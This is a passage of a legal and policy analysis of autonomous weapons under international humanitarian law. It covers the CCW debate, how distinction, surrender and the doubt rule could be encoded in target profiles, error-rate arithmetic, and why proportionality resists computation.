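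In the rest of its statement, Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument and said any document should remain a framework that records where states agree. It wanted the discussions to stay within the CCW and proceed by consensus. The delegate added that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research, development and industry, or oblige states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. She asked for the statement to be put on the record and published on the Convention's website, and the chair agreed.

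One state's reading does not bind the other 127 parties. But Türkiye's statement makes it much harder to present the group's consensus as proof that all the parties accept a customary rule on human control, because Türkiye said openly that its consent did not mean that. Türkiye also has practical experience, because its industry makes armed drones and loitering munitions. If a customary rule on control does form later, the statement could help Türkiye claim that it objected in time, provided it keeps objecting.

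The statement cannot release Türkiye from rules that were already customary before 2026. The delegate did not deny that the rules of distinction and proportionality bind her country, and she repeatedly referred to its existing obligations. She was arguing about what the new text adds to those obligations.

### When use changes the standard

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that it is a mistake to look for new norms mainly in diplomatic texts, because armed forces also make norms when they design, test and operate weapons, often without public debate. By a norm they mean a shared understanding of what is appropriate, which may or may not be law.

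Bode and Huelss's main case is air defence. Over several decades, engineers automated the detection, tracking and ranking of incoming objects, and then much of the decision to fire. The operator's job shrank to watching a screen and approving or cancelling what the computer proposed, with only seconds to decide and little information except what the computer supplied. Armies bought the systems, trained crews on them and came to regard the arrangement as normal, although no government had announced that it gave humans enough control. When the UN debate began, many states treated these systems as familiar and acceptable, so the operators' reduced role became a starting point for judging newer weapons. They conclude that the use of these systems had lowered the standard of human control while diplomats were still discussing where to set it.

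This gives a very different meaning to the practice that the ICRC describes. A supervisor on a warship can be evidence either that militaries insist on human control or that they are satisfied with very little of it. An active protection system on a tank reacts too quickly for the crew to make any decision after they switch it on. A customary rule derived from existing weapons might therefore be extremely permissive.

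The argument is persuasive about how expectations change, but changing the law takes more than a change in expectations. Armies may accept minimal supervision of autonomous weapons used against missiles at sea, because a mistake is unlikely to kill civilians, and still consider it inadequate in a town. Under the ILC's conclusions, practice changes custom only if states believe they are exercising a legal right. Other governments' silence can count as acceptance only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Armies keep much of their use of these weapons secret, which prevents other governments from protesting against it.

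Practice can, however, affect the law without creating a new rule. The duties to verify targets and cancel unlawful attacks require what is "feasible", and people judge that partly by what competent armies normally do. If armies stop equipping loitering weapons with a radio link, their lawyers may come to think that nobody can reasonably expect commanders to recall one in flight. The wording of Rule 19 would stay the same, and every state would still accept it, but it would require less of commanders. The ICRC similarly warns that without clear limits, future practice could erode the protection that IHL now gives.

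### Common rules and apparent ones

Distinction, proportionality, the basic duty to take precautions, and the bans on indiscriminate attacks and indiscriminate weapons bind every state. A designer can assume that they apply to any army that might use the weapon, including those of the six military powers outside the Protocol. It is less certain that every state must choose the less dangerous of two equivalent targets, because the United States denies that this duty is customary law. States do not share a general requirement of human control. They have agreed on wording for one several times, but neither their votes nor their practice shows that they accept any particular degree of control as a legal duty.

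Allies can therefore face different obligations when using identical equipment. Suppose a NATO force gives the same loitering weapon to a British commander and an American one. Neither may activate it if they expect it to cause excessive civilian deaths. If two enemy depots would be equally useful to destroy and one is beside a school, the Protocol obliges the British commander to choose the other. The American commander may well do the same, but the United States does not accept that Rule 21 requires it. If either commander plans to leave the weapon unsupervised for two hours, no settled customary rule on human control forbids it, so any objection has to rest on the older duties.

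## Can distinction be written as a target profile?

Distinction binds every army, but to build it into a weapon, an engineer has to turn "military objectives" and "combatants" into a target profile. The profile works only if the feature the sensor measures corresponds to the target's legal status, and still does at the moment of the strike. That is easier to achieve for objects than for people.

### Four ways to become a military objective

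Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". States outside the Protocol accept this definition as customary law.

"Purpose" here means the use that the enemy intends to make of the object later. The examples in the table are the ICRC's.

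| Route | Example | What an attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | A tank, warship or military radar | What kind of object it is |
| Location | A hill | What holding that place would do for either side |
| Purpose | A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross | What the enemy intends |
| Use | A hotel with troops staying in it | What people are doing with it now |

Nature is the only one of the four criteria that a sensor can detect in the object itself. A hotel looks much the same before troops arrive, while they sleep there and after they leave. In the ICRC's comparison, a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well hit similarly shaped trucks in which civilians are fleeing.

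Purpose is the hardest of the four to encode because the evidence for it may be nowhere near the object. A US Navy commentary gives the example of a civilian airport, whose runways can become military objectives once the runways at military bases are out of action. A sensor pointed at the civilian runway would detect no change. The Tallinn Manual, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, notes that the law provides "no particular standard of likelihood" for concluding that the enemy will convert a civilian object to military use. The conclusion need only be one that a reasonable attacker would reach from the information available.

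Military use can also end. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. The building had belonged to Iran's Revolutionary Guards many years earlier, but it was undeniably civilian by then, according to Just Security's *Expert Q&A* on the war. People choose a Tomahawk's target, but an autonomous weapon with an old list of military sites would have treated the school as a target too.

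Even a military objective by nature, such as a tank, has to meet the second condition. A burnt-out tank in a field, or an old one outside a museum, may still match a target profile, although destroying it would normally gain the attacker nothing. The user therefore has to choose a time and place where matching tanks are likely to be in service. This is much easier than predicting how the enemy will use every truck and hotel in the area.

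The ICRC wants a treaty that would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. In August 2026, it objected in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the negotiated text no longer contained such a limit. The restriction would hamper an army much more against an enemy that fights from pick-up trucks than against one that fights from tanks.

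### Targets that states classify differently

A sensor can recognise an oil storage tank quite easily, but governments disagree about when they may attack one. The US Law of War Manual counts "war-sustaining" industries among possible military objectives and gives oil refining and distribution as examples. Many states and scholars reject this category. They argue that money from oil exports is too remote from the fighting, and that almost any civilian business would qualify if paying taxes counted as sustaining a war.

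Casey Biggerstaff, who teaches at the US Military Academy, writes in *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* (Articles of War, 2026) that the American position is narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. The United States accepts that an object is not a target merely because it earns revenue, and that each extra link between the object and the fighting makes the military advantage less definite. The late Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein went further in one respect, regarding refineries, pipelines and even crude oil fields as military objectives by nature because modern armies depend so heavily on oil.

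In June 2026 Ukrainian drones twice struck a refinery that supplies about a third of Moscow's fuel. A UN humanitarian official suggested it was a civilian object, and Ukraine's ambassador replied that it made fuel for Russian tanks and combat aircraft. Biggerstaff considers plants that supply the Russian army lawful targets, but finds the legality of strikes aimed purely at export revenue too close to judge without knowing what the Ukrainians knew. He also points out that as Ukraine destroys refineries, Russia's army becomes more likely to need the remaining ones, which strengthens the case for treating them as military objectives by purpose.

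Even if an autonomous weapon identified oil storage tanks without ever making a mistake, which tanks it could strike would depend on the legal view its engineer followed. An engineer following Dinstein could let it strike every tank it finds. One following the American view would need evidence that the revenue from a particular tank pays for military action, and one following the critics would need evidence that the fuel itself goes to the army, or soon will.

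Many other objects serve both soldiers and civilians. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin (2025), in *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War*, survey such objects in categories ranging from water systems and schools to vehicles and terrain. In law, each is either a military objective or a civilian object. Schmitt (2026), in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, insists that civilian infrastructure must meet both conditions before anyone may attack it.

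These disputes are older than the debate on autonomous weapons. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina report in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that many of states' disagreements over these weapons come from long-standing disagreements over IHL itself. A designer who builds a target profile has to take a side in these disputes before the weapon is used.

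### Who may be attacked

In a war between states, soldiers are lawful targets because of their status. With exceptions such as medics and chaplains, an attacker may strike members of the enemy's armed forces at any time, even when they are asleep or far from the front, unless they are hors de combat. Everyone else is a civilian. Civilians lose their protection only "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities, for example by firing weapons, passing on the position of a target or carrying ammunition to the front line. General work in a munitions factory is too indirect to count.

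Whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities can depend on intention. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. If the thief means to sell them for personal gain, the theft is an ordinary crime and the thief remains protected from attack. If the thief is taking them to help the enemy, an attacker may treat the same theft as direct participation. Video of the two thefts could look the same, even if it captured every movement.

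Lawyers also disagree about how long participation lasts. A farmer might plant a roadside bomb every few nights and work in the fields in between. On the conventional view, the farmer regains protection after returning home from each attack. Some states hold that people remain lawful targets between attacks if they fight often enough that another attack is likely.

A similar dispute concerns members of organised armed groups, such as rebel forces. The ICRC holds that only members with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in the fighting, can be targeted at all times. Others, including the United States, consider membership of the group enough. A rebel group's full-time cook is normally a civilian under the ICRC's test but a lawful target under the wider one.

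The rules on persons are therefore not fully determinate. Two engineers could know everything about the farmer and the cook and still write different target profiles. A cautious designer could avoid the dispute by allowing strikes only on people who are lawful targets under both readings, though this would exclude some people who are lawful targets under only one. The profile would still include a uniformed soldier firing a rifle. The remaining difficulty is recognising when that soldier stops being a lawful target.

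### Recognising surrender

An attacker must spare anyone who is hors de combat. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) notes that this includes people who are unconscious, and that those who surrender must clearly express their intention to do so. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat, unless they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

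The treaty does not list the gestures that count as surrender. Many military manuals accept that soldiers on land surrender by laying down their weapons and raising their hands. The manuals differ over the white flag. The ICRC, citing a survey of state practice by the legal scholar Russell Buchan, reports that Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The British manual defines the flag's legal meaning as a request to talk, but accepts that in practice a white flag shown by a soldier or a small party has come to indicate surrender.

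Misreading a white flag can be deadly for either side. At Goose Green during the Falklands war of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised one, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they thought was a surrender. Enemy fire killed all three. An American legal handbook suggests that one group of Argentines may have been surrendering while another, perhaps unaware of the flag, kept fighting.

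A designer can avoid the dispute about the white flag by making the weapon hold fire whenever it detects one, because sparing an enemy who only wants to talk breaks no law. Enemy soldiers might then wave white sheets to keep the weapon away. Pretending to surrender to kill or capture an opponent is unlawful, but armies could not count on every enemy to obey that rule.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, explains why a machine that can find soldiers may still fail to detect that they have surrendered. His suggested profile for an armed person is a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But under the official commentary on Article 41, a soldier taken by surprise can surrender by raising both arms while still carrying a weapon. That soldier would match Sparrow's profile, and so would an unconscious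 one lying beside a rifle.

To notice surrender, the weapon would have to recognise what people are doing as well as what they are. Sparrow gives two reasons to expect this to be difficult for perhaps several decades. Computers were poor at perceiving cluttered scenes, especially through smoke or in bad light, and the signs of surrender depend on context and on what a person means by them. Computer vision has improved much since 2015, which weakens the first reason more than the second. Sparrow sees no obstacle in principle, because he thinks a sufficiently sophisticated machine could learn to do whatever a human does.

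He also considers practical remedies, including beacons that soldiers could use to signal surrender to a machine, but doubts that any of them would solve the problem entirely. He thinks much depends on whether a weapon is on a "tight" or a "long" leash, meaning how much opportunity it has to operate independently between release and impact. Nobody expects an artillery shell to detect a white flag in flight. But if a loitering weapon searches an area for two hours, soldiers have ample time to surrender, and the weapon may kill them long after they do.

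If Article 41 excused attacks on surrendering people whenever the weapon had no sensor for raised hands and nobody was watching, a commander could escape the duty by choosing a weapon with worse sensors. The article's wording might seem to allow this reading, since one could argue that nobody "should" have recognised the surrender. The ban on denial of quarter, which means fighting in a way that leaves no survivors, also counts against it. The ICRC argues that weapons unable to recognise surrender or wounds may violate that ban, depending on how they are used, particularly if an army releases them in large numbers.

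### The doubt rule

Officers often have to decide before they are certain. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires them to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether the person is one. Article 52(3) requires them, if in doubt, to presume that the enemy is not using objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, for military action.

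The second rule concerns only an object's present use, not its location or purpose, as the law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts point out in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). They also exclude means of transport, on the ground that vehicles are not ordinarily devoted solely to civilian purposes. On their reading, a truck whose status is in doubt gets no presumption under the Protocol, although its driver would still benefit from the rule on persons.

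The United States long rejected a legal presumption that people and objects are protected. Its 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained one, and warned that such a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023. The manual now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. The Pentagon said the update would clarify the law's requirements.

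As written, the American rule is now wider than the Protocol's because it covers trucks as well as schools and applies from the start, not only in cases of doubt. Nasu and Watts criticise it for going beyond what the Protocol's members accept, and consider the presumption's status in customary law unsettled. A writer for the legal site Lawfare thought the change smaller because the earlier manual had almost stated the presumption. The current manual states in a footnote that it does not adopt the rules of evidence used in court.

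An engineer could turn either version into an instruction to hold fire unless the weapon's computer is sufficiently confident that the target is military, but neither text supplies the confidence threshold the engineer needs. Britain applies the Protocol's rule only to cases of "substantial doubt". Norway's manual weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The British lawyer Bill Boothby suggests that an object's dubious character may justify striking it when the alternative is to suffer a surprise attack. The threshold could therefore differ between a ship's missile defence and a loitering weapon over a town, or for the same weapon from one day to the next.

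### How many mistakes are too many?

A confidence threshold is also less informative than it appears, because the same detector can be safe in one place and disastrous in another. Suppose an army wants to destroy enemy trucks. Its detector marks 95% of military trucks as military, but also wrongly marks 1% of civilian ones. The area contains 20 military and 2,000 civilian trucks, and the weapon examines each truck once and strikes every one it marks.

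The detector marks 95% of 20 military trucks, which is 19, and 1% of 2,000 civilian trucks, which is 20. More than half of the strikes therefore hit civilians, although the detector is wrong about only one civilian truck in a hundred. If *M* is the number of military trucks and *C* the number of civilian ones, the expected share of strikes that hit military trucks is

0.95*M* ÷ (0.95*M* + 0.01*C*).

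Now suppose the army uses the same detector on a road with 20 military and 20 civilian trucks. It still marks 19 military trucks on average, but only 0.2 civilian ones, so about one strike in a hundred is a mistake. To match that rate among 2,000 civilian trucks, the detector would have to mark only about one civilian truck in 10,000. Choosing a road with a hundredth as many civilian trucks therefore improves the result as much as making the detector a hundred times less likely to mark each one.

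The risk of marking a civilian truck also grows with time, because a weapon that circles for two hours may examine each truck repeatedly. If it looks at every truck ten times and its errors are independent, it will mark about 191 of the 2,000 civilian trucks at least once, and nearly all the military ones. Real errors are seldom independent, since a truck that looks military at first will probably look military again, so the true figure should be lower. Still, a commander can learn little from a manufacturer's error rate without knowing whether it applies to one look or a whole mission.

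No rule of IHL, including the definition of a military objective and the doubt rule, specifies an acceptable error rate. IHL does not require perfection, because the legal standard is what an attacker could reasonably have concluded at the time, and an officer who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has not deliberately attacked civilians.

The ICRC offers a stricter test for autonomous weapons. It considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against a type of military vehicle where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. With 2,000 civilian trucks, wrong strikes are practically certain, so the attack is plainly unlawful by this test. With 20, the weapon has about an 18% chance of marking at least one civilian truck. Lawyers who agree on that figure could still disagree about whether it makes a wrong strike a reasonable expectation or an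 unlikely accident.

### May an autonomous weapon target people?

The same arithmetic gives worse results for people, who usually outnumber vehicles and change status faster, sometimes within seconds. The signs of such a change are too varied to list in advance. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look like one about to shoulder it and fire. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

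An army could reduce part of the risk by using the weapon only where civilians cannot go. In a closed-off border strip, for example, anyone who triggers it is probably a combatant. But the weapon could still attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Anti-personnel mines have the same defect, and the ICRC cites the treaty that bans them as a precedent for regulating weapons aimed at people more strictly than those aimed at equipment.

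The ICRC's 2026 paper also raises concerns beyond the battlefield. Armed groups or criminals could acquire such weapons, and police forces could adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The paper proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC describes these prohibitions as additional to existing IHL. Its legal argument is that lawful uses would be very rare, not that the law already bans every such weapon.

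Opponents of a ban reply that the law should judge a weapon by what it does in use. In *Out of the loop* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher point out that the law of armed conflict has never tried to ensure a fair fight. It balances an army's interest in winning against the interest in limiting harm, so an army may use machines to protect its own soldiers if the machines can comply with the law. Better sensors would answer the objection that sensors cannot recognise surrender, and a permanent ban might prohibit weapons that had become able to recognise it.

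This reply is sound in principle, and Sparrow's concession supports it. But it does not show that any existing weapon is good enough, and better sensors would not settle whether a rebel group's cook is a lawful target.

Another reply, in Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller's *Beyond the Ban*, compares how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can comply with IHL. Soldiers also misread gestures when they are tired, frightened or angry. If a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do in the same conditions, a ban could lead to more deaths among civilians and people trying to surrender. Today's AI models make targeting errors too, so the comparison needs evidence from realistic tests.

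The comparison with soldiers refutes the idea that a weapon is unlawful merely because it could make an error. But making fewer errors than soldiers on average would not make every use lawful, because the law applies to each attack. Soldiers who see raised hands must stop shooting, however few mistakes their army makes overall. Errors by machines may also be less independent than errors by people. If thousands of weapons run the same software, and it misclassifies one way of surrendering as an attack, all of them may fire on people who surrender that way until somebody discovers the fault.

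## Can proportionality be computed?

Even if a weapon never mistakes a bus for a tank, the two may be parked side by side, and then the passengers' protection depends mainly on proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause "incidental" civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

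*Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) calls the essence of the rule uncontroversial. But *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (Sari, 2025) lists open questions about its details, including how to quantify civilian harm and military advantage, how to compare them, and at what point the harm becomes excessive.

Governments knew about the problem when they negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s. Sari recounts that several, including Romania, Iraq and Poland, opposed any such rule because it would in effect permit attacks that kill civilians. Others found the draft too uncertain and wanted to delete it or make it more precise. A third group argued that a complete ban on incidental harm was unrealistic because soldiers and civilians are often close together. The negotiators agreed on the rule once they had tied it to the duty to take precautions, but the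 final text contains no number or scale.

### What a program would need

Let *H* be the expected civilian harm and *A* the anticipated military advantage. A program cannot compare them until someone supplies an exchange rate, *w*, which states how much civilian harm one unit of advantage can balance. It also needs a threshold, *t*, which states how far the harm must exceed that balance before it is excessive. The attack is then unlawful if

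*H* > *t* × *w* × *A*.

| What the program needs | What the law supplies | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian harm (*H*) | The kinds of harm that count: death, injury and damage to civilian objects | How to add them together, and how to treat risk |
| Military advantage (*A*) | It must be military, concrete and direct | Any unit of measurement |
| Exchange rate (*w*) | Nothing | The whole value |
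| Threshold (*t*) | The word "excessive" | The number |

Lawyers can say a little about *t*. *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, from the American security think tank JINSA, points out that harm slightly greater than the value of the attack is not "excessive", because the word suggests a much larger imbalance. That puts *t* above one but does not settle how far above. To convict a person of a war crime, the statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher bar, requiring harm that is "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage. A strike can therefore break the rule without being a crime under the statute.

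A test question for AI models shows how little the wording of the proportionality rule settles. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on military legal doctrine, describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. An officer could give that answer and still not know whether to attack, because it leaves open whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

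### Estimating civilian harm

Armed forces do compute part of *H*. American planners use a method called collateral damage estimation to examine the likely effects of different weapons and recommend ways to reduce the damage, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. A classified instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff governs the method. In the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, analysts also studied civilians' daily routines and used algorithms.

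Under a 2009 version of the instruction, since made public, planners first identify the civilian buildings the weapon could affect. If there are any, they look for a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another direction of attack that would spare them. If people are still at risk, the planners estimate casualties from the floor area affected, the usual number of occupants at that time of day and a factor for how badly the weapon would affect them. Suppose the blast reaches 1,000 square metres of housing, with four people per 100 square metres at night, and the planners expect a quarter of them to become casualties. The estimate is 40 × 0.25, or ten people.

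The method has gaps that matter for a weapon that seeks out moving targets. The 2009 instruction excludes passing cars and pedestrians whose presence planners cannot predict, as well as secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition inside the target. The estimate also depends on who is counted as a civilian. In five studies, Danielson and colleagues (2024) found that people tend to assume unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies, which makes them less concerned about collateral damage. An analyst who shares that tendency will count too few civilians, so the estimate will be too low.

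Better data could narrow these gaps. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, notes that armed forces already use AI systems to help estimate collateral damage. But even a perfect estimate would give only the number of people likely to be hurt, say ten. Whether the target is worth ten casualties depends on *A*, *w* and *t*, and a model of blast and floor space contains no information about them.

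A single estimate can also hide risk. One attack might be certain to kill three civilians, while another has a one-in-ten chance of killing thirty and otherwise kills none. Both have an expected value, or average over many repetitions, of three deaths. The treaty's phrase "may be expected" does not require a programmer to use that average.

| What the program counts | Certain loss of three | One-in-ten chance of thirty |
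|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 3 | 3 |
| Most likely outcome | 3 | 0 |
| Worst foreseeable outcome | 3 | 30 |

Suppose the target could justify at most five deaths. A program that uses the average outcome permits both attacks, while one that uses the worst outcome forbids the risky attack. If the limit is two deaths, a program that uses the average forbids both attacks, while one that uses the most likely outcome permits the risky one. Lawyers who agree on every probability could still disagree about which of these measures the program should use.

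The choice matters more when the risk is repeated. An officer who takes the one-in-ten risk once will probably kill nobody. If ten weapons each carry that risk independently, the chance that at least one kills thirty people is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The average is therefore a more natural measure for a designer whose software will run in many attacks than for an officer deciding on one, but the same rule applies in both cases.

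### How far to follow the consequences

Bombing a power station may kill nobody at the site but stop the pumps that supply a city with clean water. The ICRC holds that attackers must count all reasonably foreseeable indirect harm the attack causes, however distant in time or place. Under the narrower standard in the US Law of War Manual, commanders should consider deaths that are likely very soon after the attack, for example in a hospital that loses power, but not remote harms.

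The two approaches will usually give the same *H* for a strike on a lone tank in open country, but they may differ by hundreds of deaths for a strike on a power station. Sari quotes an ICRC warning from 2024 that some recent interpretations exclude long-term effects while defining military advantage more and more generously. Each change makes an attack easier to justify without altering the treaty's text.

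Commanders must also decide how much of an operation to count when they assess military advantage. Britain, France, Germany and seven other states have emphasised that commanders should assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole" rather than of its separate parts, and the American manual says the same. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, provided the attack has defined limits. If loitering weapons attack radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defence system, the commander may judge each strike by what it contributes to that assault. Otherwise, the commander must judge the advantage of each strike separately.

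Judging strikes together rather than one at a time can reverse the verdict. Suppose a loitering weapon may attack ten radars, each strike will probably kill two civilians, and destroying any one radar would justify up to three deaths. Each strike passes on its own. All ten together will probably kill twenty civilians. If the tenth radar were worth as much as the first, destroying all ten would justify thirty deaths, and the strikes would pass together too. But suppose the radars cover overlapping areas, so that the enemy is nearly blind once four are gone. The first four might justify three deaths each and the other six only half a death each. That makes fifteen in total, fewer than the twenty expected deaths, so the strikes would fail when judged together.

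The opposite can happen when the targets depend on one another, so that an attack passes the proportionality test as a whole even though each strike would fail it alone. If the attacker's aircraft can get through only after all ten radars are gone, destroying one might justify a single death, but destroying the whole network might justify thirty.

A fixed limit per strike, based on the value of one radar by itself, would be wrong in both cases. It would permit all ten strikes on the overlapping radars and forbid every strike on the interdependent ones. The weapon would need to track the harm already done and the remaining value of the next radar, which depends on what the rest of the army has since destroyed. The states' declarations also leave room for abuse, because they refer to the advantage of the whole attack but not to the harm. A commander could justify almost any strike by weighing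 its civilian deaths against the advantage of a whole operation.

States and scholars also disagree about how to count the attackers' own safety, to which the ICRC devoted a session at an expert meeting on proportionality. When Australia and New Zealand joined the Protocol, they declared that military advantage includes the security of the attacking forces. It is harder to say how much weight this security should carry. The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that an army fighting terrorism may put its soldiers' lives before those of foreign civilians in territory it does not control. The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied that soldiers should accept the same risks for those civilians as they would for their own. Sari considers arguments based on citizenship incompatible with current law, but excluding citizenship does not settle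 how many civilian lives a soldier's safety can outweigh.

This dispute partly disappears with an uncrewed weapon. A loitering munition has no crew, so its user cannot cite the crew's safety as a reason to strike quickly or from far away. The user can still argue that destroying a tank will save soldiers the tank would have attacked. In the ICRC's view, a merely speculative advantage does not count, so this argument is much stronger for a tank already advancing on a friendly position than for one in storage.

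### The reasonable commander

Courts have avoided these calculations by asking what a reasonable person would have concluded. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

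Under the test, proportionality depends on what the commander reasonably expected before the attack. A commander who reasonably expected a building to be empty has not broken the rule merely because a family was hiding in the cellar. If the commander expected excessive civilian deaths, the attack does not become lawful because the bomb failed to explode. The death toll is therefore incomplete evidence of whether an attack was lawful. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law is unsuited to giving the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians.

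But the Galić test relies on the word "excessive" without defining it. The test works well enough for judges, who can hear evidence about one attack and reject an unreasonable decision without working out the best one. A programmer has to choose a value in advance. If one reasonable commander would accept five deaths to destroy a target and another would accept fifteen, both decisions may pass the test, so the programmer cannot use it to choose between the two numbers.

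### What experts say about the same case

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), an article in the European Journal of International Law, tested how much reasonable people disagree about proportionality by giving experts and lay people the same cases. The study comes close to testing whether the rule is determinate, because the participants all had the same facts.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes a survey of 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 American citizens. Participants read two wartime scenarios and judged how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each. The experts did not converge on an answer. Among both academics and officers, the level of agreement within each group also differed widely between Americans and non-Americans. Israeli officers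 were less tolerant of high civilian casualties than American officers.

One of the researchers, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, described the missing quantity, *t* × *w* in the formula above, as the coefficient that would turn military value into a permitted number of civilian casualties. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said. The team had hoped experts would help them find it.

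Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen had already objected in Just Security to two similar surveys about proportionality. They complained that the questionnaires did not mention the word "excessive", that the scenarios lacked context, that people had to judge the results of attacks rather than what the attacker anticipated, and that the surveys sought the views of the public instead of military experts. The scholar behind one of the surveys replied, also in Just Security, that real commanders have more context, but after considering all of it they still have to judge how much the military advantage matters.

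The 2020 study avoids one of these objections, since hundreds of its participants were officers or academic experts. The objection about context is stronger, because two written scenarios cannot reproduce a battle, and officers who share a headquarters, a mission and a legal adviser might agree more often. But that objection is much less useful to anyone who wants to program the rule, because an engineer who sets a casualty limit months before a war knows even less about the eventual target than the participants knew about theirs.

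*In Bello Proportionality*, a later article by the same researchers, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person deciding. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concluded, more practically, that applying the principle should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards. An army can adopt such procedures, but they do not provide the missing coefficient.

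More recent research suggests that values cause part of the disagreement. Petrova (2026), in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*, reports on six studies that Julia Elad-Strenger, Statman and Thomas Kessler ran with thousands of people in Israel and the United States. In most of the studies, participants read about a country defending itself that planned to strike an enemy headquarters in a populated area. They then gave the highest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable.

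Right-leaning participants consistently gave higher numbers than left-leaning ones, even when the countries were fictional. The difference mostly reflected how much people cared about harm to individuals and about fairness. Telling participants that their political allies thought otherwise did not change their answers. The researchers also asked how many deaths were unavoidable, to separate moral views from beliefs about military facts. The participants were lay people answering a moral question, so the results do not measure how lawyers apply the treaty, but they make it less likely that more information alone would bring everyone to the same number.

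A designer could still train a model on thousands of officers' verdicts to predict the typical one. The weapon's answers would then be consistent, but because the designer chose to use the typical verdict. A model trained on the American officers in the 2020 study would probably allow more deaths than one trained on the Israeli officers, although both groups judged the same cases.

### Numbers that armies have used

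Some armed forces have adopted their own numbers. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* explains that the American "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" is the number of civilian casualties an operation may risk without approval from senior leaders. The value determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful.

The cut-off values have varied widely. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, has said that strikes expected to kill about thirty civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. In the campaign against ISIS, the value was zero at one point, and BuzzFeed News describes a strike at Hatra in Iraq that, according to a military report, violated this limit. *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (Military Times, 2016) reports that the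 Pentagon then relaxed its limits. Officials told USA Today at the time that commanders in some areas could accept a probability of ten civilian casualties. In 2018 the Pentagon removed the cut-off values from its doctrine, according to Defense Daily.

After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, the Israeli military leadership authorised officers to risk killing up to twenty people in each airstrike on Hamas, according to a New York Times investigation cited by Crawford (2025). The newspaper also reported that the army issued an order letting strikes in Gaza endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, then withdrew it two days later. Some attacks killed far more than twenty people. Crawford writes that a strike on the Hamas military leader Mohammed Deif in July 2024 killed at least ninety civilians.

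Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, concluded from a strike on the Jabalia refugee camp that Israel's tolerance for civilian casualties was several times that of the United States against ISIS. Yet the Israeli officers in the 2020 study were the less tolerant group. Neither surveys nor practice therefore reveal a stable national standard for how many civilian casualties a given military advantage justifies, let alone an international one.

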